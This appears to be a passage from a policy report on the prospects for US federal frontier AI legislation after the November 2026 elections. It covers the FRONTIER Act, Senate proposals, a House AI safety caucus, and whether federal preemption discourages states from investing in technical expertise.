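As of 1 December 2026, Congress had not passed a frontier AI law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

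Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models. Senate Democrats would need four Republican votes to reach the 60 that most bills require, and President Trump could veto the result. In September, Senate leaders of both parties were discussing a different bill, which would override state laws, require developers to design against catastrophic risks, and let the government block unsafe models. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that they had published no text.

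Members of Congress have many other ideas. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists a bill to ban the release of superintelligent AI and a planned bill to require companies to keep a way to shut down their systems. Wiener wants independently verified safety standards and whistleblower protection, much as he did in California.

Congress may also become better informed. More than two dozen House members have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and investigate the causes of serious AI failures. Some Democrats want a special committee on AI, but Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions.

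States may act before Congress does. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and gained full control of six more state governments. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, said in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) that preempting state laws gets harder the longer Congress waits, because states keep passing different ones.

### Whether the threat of preemption discourages expertise

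It is unclear whether the threat of preemption changes how much states spend on expertise. A legislature that expects Congress to displace its law has less reason to pay for engineers to enforce it. Trahan's revision might have the opposite effect, because a state would need experts to write and enforce anything stricter than the federal law. Even the original FRONTIER Act would leave states some technical work, since their attorneys general could choose to receive developers' reports and sue over violations.

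The threat has not stopped every state from investing. After the December 2025 order, Virginia told its Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study how the state might use independent verifiers, and California passed its law on approving them. Both might have done more without the threat, and other states may have quietly decided to do nothing. Hiring records from the agencies that enforce the state laws would be better evidence, especially if they showed changes after each federal proposal.
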